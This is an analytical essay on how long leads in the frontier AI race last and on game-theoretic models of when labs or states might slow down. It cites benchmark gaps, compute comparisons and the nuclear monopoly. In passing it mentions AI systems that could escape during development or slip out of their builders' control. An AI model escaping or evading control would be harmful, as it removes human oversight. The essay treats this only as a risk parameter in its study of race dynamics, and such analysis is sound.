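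*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defenses that stop every incoming missile. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Some analysts think that countermeasures would defeat these methods, or that espionage would soon erase any advantage. But a government that merely believed it was about to lose its deterrent might strike first in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about which of them was ahead.

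A larger lead doesn't always give a team more time, because a rival that is hopelessly behind may have no option left but sabotage, whereas one only two months behind can still hope to catch up by working. If an attack stopped all of the leader's work for two months, the team with a three-month lead and one month in reserve would have no time left for consultation.

A leader that feared such an attack would have a reason to slow down, and it could use the time to consult. But its rivals would need a way to verify that it had slowed. Otherwise, a long consultation would look to them like more months of secret progress, and they would have those months to attack.

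## How large leads are and how quickly they close

No AI developer had a lead that was close to unreachable at the end of 2026. The two best public models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, five points more than the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score as Fable 5.2.

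The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals a little over four months of progress. Anthropic's lead on public models lasted about a week, although the same calculation on November 10 would have put the company four months ahead.

### Turning scores into months

Another way to measure a gap is to look up when the leader first had the score that the follower has now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

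Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day because the model stayed the same, and it will shrink if Moonshot releases something better. The 93-day lag measures how old Kimi's abilities are. A leader deciding whether to wait would want to know how long Moonshot needs to reach Fable 5.2's score of 368, which the lag doesn't measure.

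The two methods can also give different results. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points, or four months, between January and May 2026. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, eight points would be seven months, so the closed models had probably been improving faster than that. Epoch AI also found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the earlier pace, eight points would have been a lead of more than a year. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, because the same gap in ability amounts to a shorter lead when everyone speeds up.

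The choice of test affects the measured gap just as much. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged one of those open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap where the questions were private. This is likely because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates.

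| Test | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
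| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

On the same assumptions as before, a three-month lead is long enough for four full waits and an eight-month lead for 14. But Anthropic couldn't use either lead by itself, because its nearest rival is OpenAI. The gap to the open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, is closer to the lead the American companies would have if they acted together.

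### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public scores usually cover only released models, but on December 4, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that also included an unreleased model from November.

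If two companies look level but only one holds its models back before release, that company is ahead. Raschka added a similar warning about private models to the open-weight figures.

The new charts show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text before any further training. They give outsiders a better view than release dates do, but Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two companies' models could therefore have equal losses but quite different abilities.

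### A gap of years in computing power

The United States is much further ahead of China in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

If computing power doubled every six months, as it does in Gan's model, a gap of that size would take 23 months to close. But Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. At that pace, it would need about six years to match Colossus 2's current capacity. This compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many.

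Chip production follows a similar pattern. High-bandwidth memory is a scarce part of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's production of computing power in 2026 and roughly 100 times in 2028.

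American chip exports could shrink this gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The chip shortage already limits what Chinese companies can do. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded what its chips could handle. Yet Moonshot's next model was about three months behind the best closed one in December, so something other than chips must be keeping the followers close.

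### What cheap training means for followers

Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

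A follower could do that much training. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use. If the chips at Horinger ran together at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could do $10^{26}$ operations in about five weeks. Huawei could use its site to train a model on the scale of most of that year's Claude models, if it knew how.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) worried that unmonitored computing clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so its strongest ones could have used more computing power. His reply fairly limits the claim, but the weaker version still matters. If a leader's advantage consists largely of ideas, a rival that learns them can use them without first building a cluster like Colossus.

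Some ideas need a lot of computing power to be worth having. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A small company that stole the design would gain very little, but a country with several sites like Horinger would get most of the benefit.

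Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers have to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, but a follower that copies the result can skip most of them.

### How ideas reach rivals

People carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. The following year, they and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose models matched or beat OpenAI's best public models in 2026.

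Rivals can also learn from a product without hiring anyone, by training on its outputs or by knowing that a method works. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind the best closed models at launch. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Even a leader with no serious competitor therefore has about a year before its current abilities become widely available.

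Anthropic has tried to keep some of its knowledge from competitors. In autumn 2026 it gave the evaluation group METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy lengthens a lead, but it also makes it harder for rivals to tell how long the lead is.

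### Whether automated research widens a lead

A leader might widen its lead if its own AI systems sped up its research. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reported McCandlish's view that progress could keep accelerating as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a study by METR that is the most direct evidence so far. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

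How much calendar time would that be worth? Suppose two teams are level and equally fast, and one of them speeds up by a factor of $s$. Its rival gets the same speed-up $d$ months later. The leader's lead at that point is

$$L = d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

because it has done $sd$ months of work at the old pace, its rival has done $d$, and the rival can now cover the difference $s$ times faster. (Like the budget formula, this is only an illustration.) Doubling its pace for a year would give the leader a six-month lead. METR's full range would give it between one month and eight.

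Even a hundredfold speed-up would give the leader slightly less than 12 months, because a team can't gain more calendar time than the period when only that team has the speed-up, however large it is. To get a lead of several years this way, a team would have to be the only one with the speed-up for at least that long.

That limit disappears if the rival stays slower even after it gets the same AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model, credited to Ryan Greenblatt, in which

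$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}$$

Here labor includes work by AI systems, and computing power means the chips that run experiments. If AI made researchers four times as productive and the company bought no more chips, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. Making progress four times as fast would also require four times the computing power. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. Once that extra computing power is counted, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

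Under the same equation, a lead could become permanent. A rival with the leader's AI and equal labor but 7 percent of the leader's computing power for research would progress at about 30 percent of the leader's pace. Each month of the leader's work would take the rival 3.3 months to repeat, so the lead would grow by 2.3 months every month, reaching more than four and a half years after two years.

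Nothing like that has happened between the United States and China, whose models are still months apart despite the gap in chips. The real difference in research computing may be smaller than 14-fold, but the most likely explanation is that followers copy a lot, as Gan's rival does. An accelerated team with many more chips could therefore become impossible to catch, but only if it also stopped its ideas from leaking.

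Rivals can also achieve the same speed-up independently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist compared the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and it overtook its rivals. Anthropic had been improving a little faster than OpenAI before then. When its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025, it was again improving faster than OpenAI, so it caught up and took the lead.

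According to the formula, about a year as the only company moving at double speed should have given OpenAI a lead of about six months. OpenAI has since lost that lead. nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later, and that AI coding assistants were wrongly credited. If so, METR measured a follower catching up, and the doubling it found is poor evidence that automated research lets a leader pull away from its competitors. METR found a lower figure when it included other companies' models, which fits this explanation, but the data are too sparse to settle the question.

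In Gan's model, research that speeds itself up widens the leader's gap in ability but not its lead in months. To gain more time, the leader would have to use its temporary superiority to slow the rival down.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test on July 16, 1945, to the Soviet Union's first test on August 29, 1949.

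Spies helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviet program a year or two. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and make plutonium, and its first production reactor started up only in 1948.

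The Americans badly misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had suggested that the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the Soviets tested one the following month. A leader that had used the CIA's estimate to decide how long it could wait would have been wrong by about four years, which is as long as the whole monopoly lasted.

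The United States did use some of the time for public argument. Congress and the press spent much of a year debating whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to civilians. In June 1946, the American government also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic facilities and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed.

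Meanwhile, the United States built nuclear weapons fairly slowly. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later, and about 50 in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and the United States responded with an airlift.

The United States moved faster after it lost its nuclear monopoly. In October 1949, a committee of scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, following a mostly secret debate. This is roughly what we would expect if competition speeds up decisions and leaves less room for public debate. But the government had also kept the public out of the decision to bomb Hiroshima, when no other country was close to having a bomb. Even when the lack of a nuclear rival left room for public debate, the government chose which questions to open to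 the public.

### Which obstacle to emulation falls last

Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, understanding neurons well enough to model them, and having enough computing power to run the model. The economist Robin Hanson, among others, has argued that the course of the transition depends on which of these three technologies is ready last.

If computing power were the last technology to arrive, nobody would get far ahead. Everyone could watch chips getting cheaper, several teams would have scans and models ready, and the first emulations would be few and slow. If the neuroscience came last, one laboratory might make the final discovery when scans and chips were already available. It could then run many emulations almost at once, before its rivals knew about the discovery. If scanning came last, the lead would fall somewhere in between, because only a few organizations could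 afford the equipment, but others would probably notice them buying it.

There is already enough computing power for a first emulation. Running one at human speed would take an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, so the Horinger site could run between two and eight. But a team of a thousand, at 20,000 H100-equivalents each, would need 20 million, half of what the forecast behind *AI 2027* expected the whole world to have at the end of 2026.

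Scanning is much less advanced. Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain but not of a mouse's. Scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years. Faster optical microscopes, which photograph tissue after a gel has swollen it, might cut that to 16,000 machine-years, at a cost of about $4 billion, but nobody has built a system that works at the necessary speed and resolution.

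The neuroscience is the most uncertain of the three. Researchers have good equations for how a neuron responds to a signal over milliseconds. They don't know the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, and an emulation would need those rules to learn or form lasting memories. The best simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* can move but can't learn, even though the animal has only about 300 neurons and its wiring diagram is about 40 years old.

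The neuroscience determines what a scan has to record. Because the scan destroys the brain, a team that missed an important molecule couldn't go back for it, so no sensible team would scan a person before its methods had worked on mice. The human scan would therefore come last, whether the scanning or the neuroscience had been harder to solve. This is a reason to doubt that a sudden discovery would let one team succeed well before the others.

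A rival that knew the method would still need about a year to repeat the scan with 16,000 of the faster microscopes, or three months with four times as many. Some of the chemical preparation takes several weeks however much money a team spends. Like the plutonium, these delays give the leader some protection even after its secrets are out. But a finished emulation is a file, and a rival that stole it could skip the scan.

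## When rivals have their own reasons to slow down

Most real leads last only months, so a leading team that stops to consult can expect its rivals to catch up if they keep working at full speed. But if further progress could cause a disaster that ruins everyone, even a rival that cares only about itself may prefer to slow down.

Would the head of a leading AI company support a pause if all of its rivals were certain to join? Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" in January 2026, as quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The models below are mostly about how much restraint is possible without such an agreement.

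Shared danger alone isn't enough to make rivals slow down. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that because a disaster would ruin both sides whoever caused it, the risk doesn't affect either side's decision to race. This makes sense if one side's choice doesn't change the danger. A company that expects its rival to build the same dangerous system next month gains very little safety by holding back. Slowing down can serve a company's own interest only if it makes disaster less likely, either because the company's own work adds to the danger or because its rival will slow down in response.

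### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that choose how fast to develop, from a complete stop to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, both face a hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster happens if it hasn't happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

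Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$. Each firm can race at top speed or keep to the speed of the threshold, which the paper calls pacing. A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing one by $1 - g$.

Profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than this difference, the extra growth is worth the risk to both firms, and pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because the rival's progress hurts it whether it races or paces. If the hazard is larger than $(1-g)\alpha$, a firm on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

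| Effective hazard | What the firms can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only |

The hazard may grow as the firms get further above the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing just as bad for the firms as the changing hazard does.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a threshold that moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved the threshold at three quarters of top speed, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms then gain less by racing instead of pacing. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they care more about the worst dangers, which come late in a race.

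Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, and neither needs a contract to keep doing it. If one raced ahead, its rival would race after it, and it would risk a disaster the whole time. But if both firms are already racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

### Letting a rival catch up

A leader in this model sometimes slows down while its rival races to catch up. In one example, the leader is at the threshold, its rival is 0.1 behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader slows to half speed, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

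Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does once it catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and it ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down too, both firms stay safe from then on, and the same formulas give the leader 0.3699.

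Slowing down therefore leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off if its rival doesn't slow down too, and about 7 percent better off if it does. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that the rival will do the same, so it doesn't need much trust in the rival.

Restraint can also fail if the firms are already too far above the threshold of what they can handle safely. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of risk with no growth. If the hazard were a constant 0.9, two evenly matched firms would prefer racing to waiting once they were more than about 0.06 above the threshold.

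The example also suggests that if one of two pacing firms stopped completely to consult the public, it would fall behind at half of top speed, because its rival would keep pacing. It could then race safely, because it would be below the threshold, and it would need one month to catch up for each month it had stopped.

The rival would let the firm catch up only if the gap was small. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the rival would do better to race away once the gap exceeded about 0.29, nearly three times the gap in the example. So a firm could recover from a fairly short consultation, even if its rival had no interest in consulting anyone.

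### Hidden progress

The delay before a rival sees a firm's newest systems gives that firm more reason to cheat. During a delay of $L$, the firm can gain a lead of $L(1-g)$. After the delay, both firms will be moving at top speed, so the rival can't win that lead back.

Between the cutoffs, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms keep pacing as long as the lead a cheater could build in secret is less than about 0.30. If the hazard is 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.04, so firms that are less afraid of a disaster need to watch each other much more closely.

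Independent evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR has done, could shorten the delay. But this part of the model assumes that a new system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If a system could escape during development, secrecy would add to the danger directly.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. If competing firms see each other's moves immediately, they develop the technology further than a monopolist would, but they eventually stop. In one example, a monopolist would stop after 1.9 units of development, and the more advanced of two competing firms would stop between 1.9 and 3.5. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, however, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

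Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both always race until disaster strikes, while two rational firms will probably stop if it is weak. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster news of a rival's stopping can at first make things worse, because each firm may prefer to wait for that news before it stops. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes safe again only when the news is faster still.

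Knowing more about a rival can also be harmful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that revealing capabilities makes a race between distant rivals safer but can make a close one more dangerous. Letting a rival see that a team has slowed down encourages restraint, but letting it see exactly how easy the team would be to overtake may not.

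### The price of another month

Li Gan's work on catch-up times treated the rival's speed as given. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model of AI progress but lets several labs choose their own speeds. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A lab that devotes a lower share takes longer to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control such systems.

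Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the value of a month, $V$, which is how much the total hazard over the whole period falls if every lab arrives one month later. Suppose $N$ identical labs are equally advanced, and one of them considers arriving a month later than planned.

The lab's own work causes only $1/N$ of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the total hazard by $V/N$. But the lab also receives its rewards a month later, which lowers their value by the monthly discount rate, $r$, and it is less likely to win the prize, which represents commercial leadership.

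How much a delay lowers a lab's chance of winning depends on $\kappa$, which measures how strongly the contest rewards being early. A month of delay divides the lab's odds against any one rival by $e^\kappa$, so its chance of winning falls from $1/N$ by about $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. The prize is a share $\pi$ of the industry's total value, and the rest is business that the labs keep whether they win or lose. The prize is therefore worth $N\pi$ times what one lab expects to receive overall, so a month of delay loses the lab about $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ of its expected value.

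The lab accepts the delay if

$$\frac{V}{N} \geq r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N},$$

which is the same as

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a month's wait worth 8.3 percent would reduce it to about 73 percent if all three labs waited and about 74 percent if only one did.

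A common rule that slowed every lab equally would have a hurdle of only $r$, or 0.25 percent. The labs would get the whole reduction in hazard, and none would lose ground to the others. The hurdle is also $r$ when $N = 1$, so in this model a lab with no competitors would slow down as much as three labs under a common rule.

### Eighteen months or 69

Whether the hurdle is 8.3 percent or 0.25 percent greatly affects how fast the labs go and how much danger they accept.

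| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Because computing power keeps doubling, even a share of 0.06 percent eventually supports a lot of research.

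Most of the rush seems to come from the prize. If speed didn't affect who won it, the three labs would take 55 months without any common rule, and this change alone would remove 91 percent of the risk that racing adds. But that figure assumes the prize changes first. If each lab first counted all the danger its own research causes, changing the prize would remove only the last 39 percent. Neither percentage measures the effect of the prize alone, because the prize and the danger labs don't count multiply each other's effects.

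Labs would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published every finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But companies publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

One lab can't lower the risk much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, the rivals would arrive about 49 months before the cautious lab, leaving it about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

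A shorter delay lowers a lab's expected payoff much less. Suppose a lab arrives 12 months after its two rivals, which don't change their own plans. Its chance of winning falls from 33 to 17 percent, but everyone's chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25 to 32 percent. By the same formulas, the lab's expected payoff falls by only about 6 percent. A delay of a single month would lower it by almost nothing, because a racing lab has already chosen the speed at which the gains and losses from one more month are equal.

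In Gan's example, a year's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff only slightly because half of the industry's value is business that labs keep even if they lose. If the winner took everything, the same 12 months would reduce the lab's expected payoff by about 37 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on premise 4 of the race argument. A team that could finish second and still have a say could reasonably wait much longer.

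Rivals might also speed up when one lab slows down. Gan finds that when the labs are nearly level, rivals slow down in response if the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. The three-lab example is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one lab.

### What the numbers rest on

The 8.3 percent hurdle rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capabilities. Gan chose the value of $\kappa$ to produce that split. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

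The broad result holds under many other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and the common rule would reduce the risk to about 4 percent. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the racing hurdle rises to 10.4 percent a month, and labs under a common rule would take 84 months.

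No value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose to spend half of their computing power on capabilities if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is less than about 12 percent. When the danger is that low, labs gain so little by waiting that they would spend more than half on capabilities even without a prize for speed.

A short period is a more serious problem for a team that thinks very fast. If the same 75 percent risk is concentrated in nine months, each month with a dangerous system carries more risk, and hurrying through that stage removes some of the danger. With $\kappa$ at its original value, racing labs would spend 95 percent of their computing power on capabilities and finish in seven months. Restraint out of self-interest may therefore be weakest in the fastest transitions.

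Better safety research can also encourage racing. If the research became 25 percent more productive and labs didn't change their behavior, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs would feel safer and speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

### More competitors

Adding labs raises the hurdle in Gan's model, because each lab creates a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two racing labs have a hurdle of 5 percent a month and finish in about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs have a hurdle of 10.6 percent a month and finish in less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

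These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab added its own danger, the labs might become more cautious as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

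Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is close to Tan's argument. A firm in a crowded race can't prevent the disaster by leaving, and it would lose its chance to win.

In the paper's model, if a firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, labs respond much less, and may not respond at all to a small slowdown. A leading team that hoped to start a general slowdown by setting an example would need to know which model is closer to the truth, and neither includes data on how companies react.

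An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that puts everyone's survival at risk if it goes beyond an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from going from one competitor to two, and adding more makes the players less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can last.

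The two results make it hard to say that more rivals always leave less room for waiting. They don't directly contradict each other, since the players in one model choose how much risk to take and the firms in the other divide a fixed pool of resources. In both Gan's model and Polborn's, though, moving from one competitor to two adds danger.

### Governments that fear losing control

Countries might also stop for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built, which would be a catastrophe for both states. The harm from that catastrophe, $C$, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.

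If a state's rival is pausing, it does better to pause as well when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the technology. $W$ is how much better winning is than losing safely, and $q$ is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A similar formula applies if the rival is racing.

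Take the frontrunner from the earlier example, which has a lead of 0.3 and an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause. If losing is worth nothing, the formulas give these minimum values of $C$:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Always | 0.16 |
| State that is behind | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Either of two level states | 1.1 | 3.9 |

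The frontrunner needs very little persuasion to pause. If both states race, it wins safely only 75 percent of the time, because some of its victories end in catastrophe. If it pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning safely falls by less than two percentage points, and the total chance of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to 4 percent.

The state that is behind has a harder choice because pausing further reduces its already poor chance of winning. If it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 2.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both states pause. If both states put that ratio between 0.16 and 2.7, the frontrunner pauses and its rival races. The authors call this situation Subversion. It is awkward for a leading team that wants to consult, because the team would have a selfish reason to stop but its rival would use the time to try to overtake it.

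When two states are evenly matched and the harm from a catastrophe is in the middle range, between 1.1 and 3.9, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

A less complete victory would make restraint easier. If a state that lost safely still got 30 percent of what the winner got, the trailing state would join a pause at a cost of 1.6 instead of 2.7. A leader could therefore encourage its rival to slow down by convincing it that they would share the benefits.

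It is hard to tell how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that they are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government would give up a chance of supremacy to avoid the risk. RAND, an American research organization, has its own model of the race between states, which suggests that their incentives will continue to favor faster development.

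### Waiting for safety and waiting for the public

Rivals in these models slow down because waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether waiting would help in reality depends mostly on how much safety researchers can learn in the extra time. In Gan's main example, researchers working at the usual level of effort halve the danger of any given system in about eight months. If they learned nothing, a slower lab would spend more months with dangerous systems, and the labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

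*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. The eight-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a year's pause.

A public consultation wouldn't have the same effect unless the team continued its safety research while it waited for an answer. If the team stopped all its work, it would learn nothing that made its systems safer. Its rivals would also have no reason to wait for the public's answer unless they expected that answer to reduce the danger.

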